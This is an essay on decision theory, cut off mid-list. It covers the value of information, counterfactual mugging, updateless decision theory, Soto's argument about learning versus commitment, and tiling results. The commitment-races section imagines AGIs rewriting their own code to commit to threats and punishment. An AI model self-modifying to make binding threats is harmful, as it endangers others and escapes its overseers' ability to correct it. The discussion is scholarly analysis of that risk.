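# Learning from Evidence and Keeping Commitments in Decision Theory: Attempts to Combine Them

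## Learning, commitment and where they conflict

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, state or computer program, should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Two pieces of practical advice recur in the subject. The first is that an agent should find out what it can before it chooses, because better-informed choices are usually better. The second is that it should be the kind of agent whose promises and threats others can rely on, because much of what it gets from others depends on what they expect it to do.

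Learning from evidence and keeping commitments can conflict. An agent that updates replaces its probabilities with those conditional on what it has learned, and chooses by the new ones. It will sometimes find that it no longer has any reason to do what it would earlier have been glad to promise. An agent that continues to choose by its original probabilities keeps the promise, but it also fails to correct any mistakes in those probabilities. Philosophers and economists have argued over versions of this problem for decades, and since about 2009 researchers who study how artificial agents might reason have added several proposals for combining the benefits of learning and commitment.

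### Expected utility, and two ways to rate an act

The standard theory begins with states, which are ways the world might be that the agent does not control, and outcomes, which are the things the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, weighted by the state's probability. L. J. Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences among acts meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility. Torsell (2024) stresses in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are one agent's degrees of belief and need not match any objective frequency.

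An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before receiving new information. Conditioning is the usual rule for revising them. After the agent learns e, its new probability for a state s is the old probability of s and e together, divided by the old probability of e.

This leaves open which probabilities to attach to an act when the act is evidence about the state. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) rates it by what it is evidence for. The two differ in a standard example where a lesion disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, deciding to smoke is evidence of the lesion, which lowers smoking's rating, at least if the smoker has no other evidence that already accounts for the correlation. Under CDT, this evidence doesn't affect the rating, because refraining would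 not remove a lesion.

### Why free information helps

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. On the view he was attacking, both are correct relative to their evidence. For example, the probability that a horse called Eclipse wins may be one number given only the jockey's name and another given the jockey's name and many other facts, and neither number is wrong. I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967, showing that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell traces the same idea back through Savage to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

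For example, a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.4. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. On the prior alone, carrying has an expected utility of 6.8 and leaving has 6, so she carries it. If she can first read a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time whether or not it rains, her decision will depend on what it predicts. If it predicts rain, her probability of rain rises to about 0.73 and she carries the umbrella. If it predicts a dry day, her probability falls to about 0.14 and she leaves it. Before she reads the forecast, this plan has an expected utility of 8.08, which is 1.28 more than deciding without it.

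For the general proof with two states and two acts, call the states s₁ and s₂, the acts a and b, and the possible results of the observation e₁ and e₂. For any act x and result e, define

V(x, e) = P(s₁ and e) · u(x, s₁) + P(s₂ and e) · u(x, s₂).

This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is e. An agent that does not look has to take the same act in every case, so the best it can expect is the larger of these two sums:

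V(a, e₁) + V(a, e₂) and V(b, e₁) + V(b, e₂).

An agent that looks can choose separately after each result. It therefore expects

max[V(a, e₁), V(b, e₁)] + max[V(a, e₂), V(b, e₂)].

The first maximum is at least V(a, e₁) and the second is at least V(a, e₂), so their sum is at least the value of choosing a without looking. The same is true for b. Looking is therefore never worse than not looking, and it is strictly better whenever no single act is best after both results.

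The proof assumes that making the observation does not itself lower the agent's utility, and that the agent will condition on the result and then maximise expected utility. It also uses the same probabilities and utilities whether or not the agent observes. This is harmless in the weather example, because the walker doesn't change the weather by reading the forecast. But it assumes that nobody's behaviour depends on whether the agent learns or on how the agent would respond to what it learns, and that assumption fails in every problem below.

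Opinions differ on how to describe the failures of Good's theorem. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false and looks for the fault in the proof's presuppositions. Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore which holds that apparent exceptions are cases where learning has a hidden cost, and that the theorem stands once the agent accounts for it. Whether that defence works depends on where the cost arises, which is easier to see in a specific example.

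### Counterfactual mugging

An honest predictor can tell what an agent would do in situations that never arise. It tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. The coin has come up heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

| | After heads | After tails | Expected before the toss |
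|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being a payer has an expected value of $450 and being a refuser is worth nothing, if utility is proportional to money. After heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov (2009) introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with heads and tails swapped and a prize of $10,000. He also ruled out the obvious ways to avoid the conflict. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect, and it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract to pay.

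CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. Paying causes nothing good, and it isn't evidence of anything good either, because an agent that has conditioned on heads assigns tails a probability of zero. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call such theories "updateful" and contrast them with updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends paying.

Good's proof fails at the step where the agent picks the best act after each result separately. In the mugging, what the agent receives after tails depends on what it would have done after heads, so the two parts of the sum are no longer independent. Suppose the predictor asks a CDT agent, before the agent hears how the coin fell, whether it will pay if the result is heads. The agent binds itself to pay and expects $450. If it hears the result first, it expects $0, so the free information lowers its expected payoff by $450.

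The hidden-cost defence fits this case badly. A payer hears the same result as a refuser and still keeps the full $450 of expected value, so hearing the result is harmless. The refuser loses expected value by letting the result change the choice.

The predictor does not have to be infallible. If it is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, a payer's expected gain is ½(1,000q − 100) and a refuser's is ½ × 1,000(1 − q). Paying is therefore the better disposition when q exceeds 0.55, an accuracy that a fairly good judge of character could reach.

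In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader described a lottery with two tickets left, at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out, it loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people would feel they owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that the analogy is imperfect because you will keep seeing Bob and want him to do you such favours again, and because nothing in the story makes his handing over a winning ticket depend on your willingness to pay for a losing one.

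A different objection imagines a second predictor that gives a prize to exactly those agents that would have refused to pay the first. According to this objection, an agent that might as easily meet either one has no reason to prepare for the first. One reader calculated that, if the prize is ten times the payment, paying remains the better policy as long as the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. The objection does show that the case for paying depends on a prior, and that an agent with a strange enough prior would be right, given its own beliefs, to refuse. It does not justify refusing in the problem as Nesov posed it.

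### The same problem with a digit of pi

Replace the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor will ask for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and if the digit is odd it will pay $1,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that has not computed the digit has no better estimate than one half for either answer, so beforehand the sums come out as they did for the coin: $450 for a payer and nothing for a refuser. Then it turns out that the digit is even. This is counterlogical mugging. (To rule out a swindler who looks up an even digit first, let the agent name the position before it knows what the game is.)

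The agent here is logically uncertain, meaning it is unsure what follows from things it already knows. More computation would remove this uncertainty, without any new observation of the world. So in this version, the agent can get the information that puts the $450 at risk just by thinking.

Unlike a coin toss, a digit of pi could not have turned out differently, so the agent that pays is paying for the sake of a case that was never possible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a short 2012 post, argues that if an agent bets on digits of pi as it bets on coins, consistency seems to require it to keep one unchanging set of probabilities about mathematics and to go on paying even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post ends with the question of whether there is any way to avoid this.

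One reply is that the problem is not well defined, because there may be no fact about what an agent would do if an odd digit were even. A partial answer is that the predictor can run the agent's decision procedure on the message "the digit is even", which gives a definite result whatever the digit is. This answer is weaker when the agent can check the digit for itself, because the procedure might then detect that the message is false, and it is much less clear what the predictor should conclude from its behaviour.

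### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers and economists ran into a related problem long before anyone wrote about predictors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which each choice in a series looks sensible but the series as a whole serves the agent badly. For example, someone means to save for retirement, but as each chance to save approaches, spending becomes more tempting, and she spends instead.

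The older example, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses to set out the options, is Ulysses and the sirens. He would most like to hear the song unbound and then sail home. He foresees that once he hears it he will want to stay on the island for good. There are three ways to deal with a foreseen change of mind:

- A naive agent assumes that it can follow any plan it likes, and sets off on the one that looks best now. Naive Ulysses leaves himself untied and never gets home.
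- A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts what it will want at each later point, strikes out the plans it would abandon, and takes the best of the rest. Sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast.
- A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even at a point where it would prefer, on a fresh look, to do something else. Resolute Ulysses, if a person could manage it, would hear the song untied and sail on.

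People seem to differ in which of these approaches they follow. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded subjects' evaluations of a problem as well as their decisions. It found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated.

Suppose the predictor announces the mugging before it tosses the coin. A naive agent plans to pay and expects an average gain of $450, but refuses when the coin lands heads. A sophisticated agent knows that it will refuse, so it expects to gain nothing unless it can bind itself to pay. Nesov's example of a way to do this is a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it doesn't hand over the $100. A sophisticated agent would pay up to $450 for such a contract. A resolute agent pays the $100 without a contract because it planned to.

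The parallel with Ulysses is limited because the sirens change what he wants, whereas the mugged agent wants money throughout and only its knowledge changes. We can easily dismiss Ulysses's judgment under the sirens' influence as deluded, but it is harder to dismiss the later judgment of an agent that has only learned something true. This is why many decision theorists think the agent should refuse to pay, and regard the lost $450 as bad luck in meeting a predictor that rewards a disposition to act unreasonably.

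### What an updateless agent holds fixed

Resolute choice requires a plan, and in Nesov's version the agent had no time to make one. An updateless agent pays anyway. It works out which policy is best according to its prior, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. It then takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation, even if it never drew up the policy in advance.

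The name has misled people into picturing an agent that shuts its eyes. An updateless agent looks at the world, remembers what it sees and acts on it. The walker with the umbrella shows how. Two possible forecasts and two acts make four policies, and by her prior they are worth:

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 6.8 |
| Always leave it at home | 6 |
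| Carry it after a forecast of rain, otherwise leave it | 8.08 |
| Leave it after a forecast of rain, otherwise carry it | 4.72 |

An updateless walker follows the third policy. She reads the forecast and heeds it, as an updateful walker does. The two agree whenever the assumption behind Good's theorem holds, because the value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation, and an agent that updates maximizes the sum by maximizing each term.

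The two kinds of agent choose differently when the terms are entangled, as they are in the mugging. The updateful agent chooses the action that is best by the probabilities it holds after seeing heads. The updateless agent also sees heads and knows that the coin did not land tails. But it rates the possible reactions to heads by the prior, which stays fixed and gives each side of the coin a probability of one half.

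### Chicken

Opponents who try to predict how you will respond are common, even though reliable predictors offering odd wagers are rare. Demski and colleagues give the example of a threat to retaliate. An agent that follows CDT or EDT might wish it could make the threat credible, but once the other side has defied the threat, retaliating would hurt the agent and gain it nothing, so it will not follow through. An opponent who understands this has no reason to take the threat seriously.

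The game of Chicken is the simplest model of such a contest. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver who picks the row.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does. If the other driver dares with probability p, daring has an expected utility of 1 − 11p and swerving has an expected utility of −p, so daring is better when p is below one tenth.

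If you put p at 0.05 and have no further information, you dare and expect 0.45. If you could see the other driver's move before choosing your own, you would dare if they swerved and swerve if they dared, and you would expect 0.90. Good's theorem holds and looking is worth 0.45, provided that the other driver's choice is independent of yours.

Without that proviso, the other driver knows that you will look and that you will choose the best reply to whatever you see. He then has every reason to dare, since you are certain to swerve if he does, and you get −1. The chance to look lowers your payoff from 0.45 to −1 because your choice now depends on his.

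A driver who had visibly thrown away the steering wheel before seeing anything would have scored 1 against an opponent who looks and gives way. But the opponent can reason the same way, and if both throw away their wheels before either has looked, they collide and each gets −10. Commitment races are considered dangerous because they can lead to this kind of collision.

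## The argument that the two benefits cannot be fully combined

Game theorists have long known that information can hurt a player, as looking hurt the driver. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, explain this with two firms that make the same product and each choose how much to produce. Suppose the profit on each unit is $12 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make in total. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units at a profit of $4 per unit and earns $16. If one firm, the follower, instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader makes 6 units because it knows that the follower's best reply is to make 3. The profit on each unit drops to $3, so the leader earns $18 and the follower earns $9, which is $7 less than when it couldn't see the leader's output.

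The follower would like to see the leader's output and then make 4 units anyway, since a leader that expected this would go back to making 4. But if the leader makes 6, the follower earns $8 by making 4 and $9 by making 3. A follower that maximizes its profit will make 3, and the leader knows this. As Bertschinger and colleagues say, the follower cannot credibly ignore what it has seen.

*Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) credits *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) with the finding that players may prefer to give up useful information. The 1990 paper studies a "maven", an outsider who knows things the players do not and can steer the game by choosing what to tell them.

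The follower loses because the leader knows the follower will look. If the follower looked in secret, the leader would still make 4 units and the follower would lose nothing. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects on these grounds to the usual statement of the result, which compares the equilibria of two different games. He treats both situations as parts of one larger game and shows that a player who learns more while everyone else's information stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

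The effect does not occur in every game. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a class of games in which more information benefits everyone, because a single outcome is best for all the players. Chicken and the two firms fall between these two kinds of game. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player has less information and a higher expected payoff, unless the permitted changes are restricted in advance. However, the change may alter more than the player's information, so the higher payoff may not be due to the loss of information alone.

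### Soto's argument

There seems to be an easy remedy for an agent in the follower's position. It can learn everything and then decide which information to use, since nothing forces it to act on a fact just because it knows it. In February 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents that are uncertain about mathematics, argued that this remedy fails. His argument runs roughly as follows:

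1. An agent sometimes does better by letting its action depend on a fact, because it can then fit the action to the circumstances.
2. It sometimes does worse by letting its action depend on a fact, because others respond to that dependence, or because it stops cooperating with its own counterfactual selves.
3. The agent cannot list in advance every situation in which a fact will help or hurt, so it needs a general rule for deciding which facts to act on.
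4. The rule's verdict either depends on what the agent has learned or does not.
5. If the verdict does depend on it, so does the agent's action, and the agent has lost its commitment power.
6. If the verdict does not depend on it, the agent has chosen by its prior when to use information. That is an updateless commitment, and it preserves any mistakes in the prior.

Therefore no rule secures both benefits in every situation. Deciding what to use after learning everything only moves the problem up a level.

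In Chicken, for example, suppose you see your rival's move before you make your own. A stubborn rival dares whatever you do, while an adaptive rival knows your rule and chooses his best reply to it. If your rule is to swerve when you see your rival dare, both rivals dare and you get −1. If your rule is to dare anyway, the adaptive rival swerves and you get 1, but you crash into the stubborn one and get −10.

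An adaptive rival can adjust to whatever you let your response depend on. If you try to find out which kind of rival you are facing and swerve only for the stubborn kind, an adaptive rival gains by making himself stubborn, for instance by throwing away his steering wheel where you can see it. If you refuse to give way to anyone who became stubborn on purpose, a rival who knows this will arrange to look as if he had always been stubborn.

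### What the argument establishes

Step 4 is true by definition, because the rule's verdict either depends on what the agent has learned or it doesn't. Step 6 is nearly true by definition, because an agent whose rule doesn't depend on what it learns must have settled on the rule beforehand, and that is what makes the commitment updateless. But Soto overstates the point when he adds that such an agent does not use the information in any way. The updateless walker does use the forecast, but she cannot revise her view of when to use it.

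Steps 2 and 5 depend on the assumption that someone can predict the agent's response better than chance and will act differently because of that prediction. The walker could let her rule for heeding forecasts depend on everything she has learned without losing anything, since the weather does not react to her rule. One reader of Soto's argument pointed out that even in a contest, an agent can make itself hard to predict by letting its choice depend on obscure details of its own past. This makes the agent harder to exploit, but it also gives up the commitment power that comes from being predictable.

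The claim in step 3 that the agent cannot foresee every relevant situation also depends on the agent and its world. Judged by the agent's own prior, the two benefits do not conflict, because the updateless policy already includes the best choices about when to act on new facts. The agent loses out only if the prior is wrong or incomplete. Soto accepts this, but he expects losses because he thinks the world is too complicated for any prior to cover, especially when it contains other agents who are also trying to predict and outwit one another.

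The argument therefore rules out a rule that does as well as possible in every environment, whatever the agent's prior. It doesn't establish how large the loss has to be, and some rules lose much less than others. Another reader proposed seeking a fair arrangement first and, if the rival refuses, risking a crash just often enough that refusing leaves him worse off. In Chicken, you might swerve if the rival swerves, and dare one time in ten if he dares. Daring then gives him an average payoff of −0.1, while swerving gives him 0, so an adaptive rival swerves.

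| Your rule | Your payoff against a stubborn rival | Your payoff against an adaptive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of what he does | −1 | −1 |
| Always dare | −10 | 1 |
| Swerve if he swerves; if he dares, dare one time in ten | −1.9 | 0 |

The rule in the last row is not the best one against either rival, but it has the highest expected payoff of the three if you think the chance of a stubborn rival is between about 11 and 53 percent. Below that range it is best to always dare, and above it to do the opposite of what the rival does. The right choice depends on your prior, as Soto says, but a mixed rule can greatly reduce how much you lose from a mistaken prior.

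Soto asked why an agent following the proposal should still risk the crash once it knows that the rival is daring, unless it cares about fairness for its own sake. He also asked why the rival should accept the agent's idea of fairness instead of punishing the agent for not sharing the rival's. Even so, he thinks practical measures like this could shrink the problem, conceivably to almost nothing, though he is not sure he is that optimistic.

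### When the agent can foresee where a fact will matter

Soto himself describes an exception. Suppose an agent knows that it will face exactly two situations involving the trillionth digit of pi. A quiz host will pay it $200 for saying correctly whether the digit is even or odd, and a predictor will put it through the counterlogical mugging with the same digit. Before the agent knows the digit, its options are worth:

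| Where the agent acts on the digit | Quiz | Mugging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Nowhere | $100 | $450 | $550 |
| Only in the quiz | $200 | $450 | $650 |

The agent can get the full $650. It can commit to working out the digit when the host asks and forgetting it straight afterwards, or it can learn the digit now and commit to paying the predictor regardless. Either way, it gets the full value of both the fact and the commitment.

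This works because the agent has a complete list of situations. If it might also meet situations it has not thought of, some resembling the quiz and others the mugging, it needs a default for them. If it acts on the digit by default, it will refuse to pay a predictor it did not anticipate. If it ignores the digit by default, it will guess at questions it could have answered. The better default depends on which sort of situation arises more often and how much is at stake, which the agent does not know. Soto thinks this is normal for real agents, who often do not even know which facts they will have the chance to learn.

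### Commitment races

An agent that expects to lose its power to commit as it learns has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when several agents have this reason at once.

In a game of Chicken with the same payoffs, an agent is 95 percent sure that its rival will learn of its commitment and yield. By the same calculation as before, it expects 0.45 from committing to dare. It would get only 0 if both drivers coordinated and swerved, so it commits. But if the rival has the same payoffs and confidence and has not yet heard of the commitment, the rival commits too, and each gets −10.

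Committing is better than a certain 0 only if the agent is more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure that the rival will yield. An agent that expects to get −1 if it waits, because the rival will have committed first, should commit whenever it is more than 9/11 (about 82 percent) sure. Agents that fear a race therefore commit on weaker evidence, which makes a collision more likely.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

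Whether an agent commits "first" depends on whether it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. Two agents could commit years apart and still end up in conflict if neither knew about the other when it committed.

One of his examples involves two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), hypothetical AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then alters itself so that it will punish anyone who bullies it. But one regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

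The two standards can differ even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is $10 for A and $5 for B, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to $11.67, and each judges the other to be making an unfair demand that it has committed to punish.

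Kokotajlo argues that the race would push even intelligent agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, although they would weigh the benefits of further thought against those of committing early. He is answering the objection that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming and make a better commitment. Macé, Clifton and Kollin share his worry in *Open-minded updatelessness*, and add that early AGIs may be unaware of some relevant possibilities when they commit.

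Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or carry them out, so there is little reason to expect machines to do so. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AGI could do it by altering its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

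The example of the two drivers shows that agents can collide even if neither miscalculates, and that each commitment can look reasonable to the agent that makes it. It doesn't show how often agents would be so confident about rivals they know so little about. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also have modelled, but this doesn't remove the danger, because an FDT agent whose prior favours committing early can end up in the same race.

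### Why thinking can count as learning

Thinking about a rival can reveal what he is likely to do, so it carries the same risk as looking at what he has done. An agent therefore can't be sure to avoid this risk by thinking the matter through before it looks.

Suppose you begin 95 percent sure that your rival will yield. You then consider that he has the same payoffs as you and perhaps the same confidence, so he has the same reason to commit. This thought might lower your confidence to 50 percent, even though you have observed nothing new about him. Daring would then have an expected utility of −4.5 and swerving −0.5, so you swerve. But if he can predict that you will reason this far and then give way, he can safely commit. If he had expected you to stop thinking at 95 percent and throw away your wheel, he would have had a reason to swerve.

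Soto describes reasoning about the incentives in a game as a very rough simulation of the rival. An agent that reasons this way for even a few minutes can learn something that it will later wish it had not acted on. The same happens to an agent that works out the digit of pi before a counterlogical mugging.

One reader objected that neither agent can go first. If each is a fixed procedure, what it will do is already settled, and its calculation only reveals the answer. Soto agreed that each procedure's output is already a fact, but neither agent knows that fact while it is still deciding. An agent has no reason to hurry if it believes its rival's action is independent of its own. It starts racing to commit when it believes that committing, or even following one line of thought instead of another, makes the rival more likely to yield.

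Another reader suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, and it still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. It refuses to pay in the counterlogical version, which the reader accepted because such cases are probably rare. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply distinguished, but he was more worried that other agents would not follow the same rule. In Chicken, a driver who always thinks the matter through will give way to one who committed without thinking, so an agent that follows the suggestion escapes the pressure to commit early only by accepting this loss.

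### Whether an updateless agent has to avoid information

Soto described updateless agents as scared to learn anything beyond their prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two researchers who proposed FDT, objected that this gets updatelessness backwards. On his account, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this stays coordinated with its past and counterfactual selves whatever it finds out, so it never needs to remain ignorant. He allowed one exception, a perverse agent that punishes others just for having learned something, and he thought such an agent would have to lose by doing so.

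The example of the two firms illustrates his point. An updateless follower that had settled on making 4 units could watch the leader as closely as it liked. If the leader knew the follower's policy, it would also make 4 units, and the follower would keep its $16.

Soto agreed, and said that he had perhaps unfairly caricatured the updateless agent as afraid of information, but his argument did not depend on that description. The agent can learn whatever it likes, but it must still choose in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts, using a prior that may be wrong. Suppose the follower's policy is to make 4 units whatever the leader does, and the leader turns out to be committed to making 6. The follower then earns $8 instead of $9 each time they meet, even though it sees the leader's output.

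He added that agents with different priors will choose differently about this, and their policies may then clash. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate, but Soto said he had not seen a convincing argument that they would.

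## Choosing every action from a fixed prior

An agent that wants to keep all of its commitment power can choose every action by its original prior, however much it has learned since. Soto accepts that such an agent loses nothing, judged by its own prior. Updating and then maximizing expected utility is one of the policies the agent compares, so it rejects that policy only if another has higher expected utility under the prior.

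An updateful agent, by contrast, has a reason to change itself if it hears of the mugging before the toss. An AI system might do this by rewriting its own program. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where the theory first appeared, describes such rewriting as risky in itself. An updateless agent has no reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues compare it to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all its possible selves. The self that sees heads pays so that the self that sees tails benefits.

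The philosopher Edward McClennen gave an older argument of this kind for resolute choice, most fully in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent doesn't have to give anything up to bind itself, so it does better than a sophisticated agent by the sophisticated agent's own preferences. Critics ask what reason the resolute agent still has to take a step that leaves it worse off when it has already received the plan's benefits or can no longer get them. The same question applies to the updateless agent, which can't appeal to an earlier plan because it never made one.

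### The best action or the best policy

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and it must choose a string to output.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. When it observes o, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

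E[u | π(o) = a].

Here u is utility, and π(o) = a means "my policy responds to o with a". The expectation uses the prior, so the agent does not condition on having observed o. In counterfactual mugging, o is the news that the coin landed heads. Under the prior, paying has an expected utility of 450 and refusing has 0, so an agent using UDT 1.0 pays.

Within six months Dai found that this rule can fail when an agent needs to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who asks an agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these terms throughout.

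Pressing green twice is best. But suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of only 0.2 to its pressing green on the other occasion, and the agent doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about that one. Pressing green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so UDT 1.0 presses red. It reasons the same way on the other occasion and ends up with $5. It would press green only if its prior gave a probability of more than one third to its pressing green on the other occasion.

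The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If it couldn't, it would respond the same way on both, and under UDT 1.0 it would compare $10 for green with $5 for red.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[u | my policy is π].

The button problem has four policies. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore presses green both times, regardless of what a UDT 1.0 agent would have expected itself to do.

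McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally as a calculation that requires no input. The algorithm scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, and then looks up the response to whatever input arrives. This removes the coordination problem but requires a lot of computation. With 20 possible observations and two actions available after each, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) policies to score, whereas UDT 1.0 only has to compare two actions when an observation arrives.

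The two versions agree whenever a policy's value is the sum of separate contributions from each response, because improving any response then improves the whole policy by the same amount. They can disagree when the value of one response depends on another response, as in the buttons example.

### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

If updateless agents don't need commitments, they should also have no reason to replace their own decision procedure. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this, and in March 2025 they offered three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. CDT and EDT do not tile in general, as counterfactual mugging shows.

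Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for these agents because it implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the 2025 theorems are about such agents.

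A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. For any policy π, the theorem for UDT 1.1 uses an effective policy eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π but no self-modification. For example, if a robot following π solders its own circuits so that it will turn left at the next junction, a robot following eff(π) only pretends to solder, then turns left anyway.

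The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | my policy is π₁] = E[u | my policy is π₂].

A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked in another direction, but not for running on a particular kind of processor. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

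If a policy π includes self-modification, eff(π) does not, so applying eff again changes nothing and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by fairness they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy there is an equally good one without self-modification, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a theorem that respects what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle. The principle requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do and must rely on more general knowledge of how that self decides.

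UDT 1.0 suits such a theorem better because it makes each choice only after the observation arrives. But an agent stuck on the red button would have a reason to rewire itself to press green, so the second theorem has to exclude such cases, which it does by assuming policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy, judged singly, must be at least as good as the action the agent takes. The red button case violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but a single press of green looks worse than a press of red. Given both fairness and coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper acknowledges that this result relies too heavily on the coordination assumption, which comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

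### Trusting a choice before knowing what it will be

The third theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones, so that the agent comes to trust itself by reasoning about its own procedure. The theorem covers only simple self-modifications, each of which fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further self-modification.

Suppose that on Monday a robot could rewire itself to turn left at a junction on Tuesday. The proof compares this with leaving itself alone:

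1. By "fine-grained fairness", rewiring itself to turn left is worth the same as pretending to do so on Monday and then turning left on Tuesday.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair available, where a pair consists of a Monday action without self-modification and any Tuesday action.
3. By "faith in joint argmax", the robot expects at least as much from the best Monday action combined with "whichever Tuesday action belongs to the best pair" as it does from the best pair itself.
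4. By "action coordination", the robot is certain that the Tuesday action UDT 1.0 rates highest is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. By "knowledge of decision procedure", the robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday. Saying that it will do so therefore adds nothing to what it already believes.

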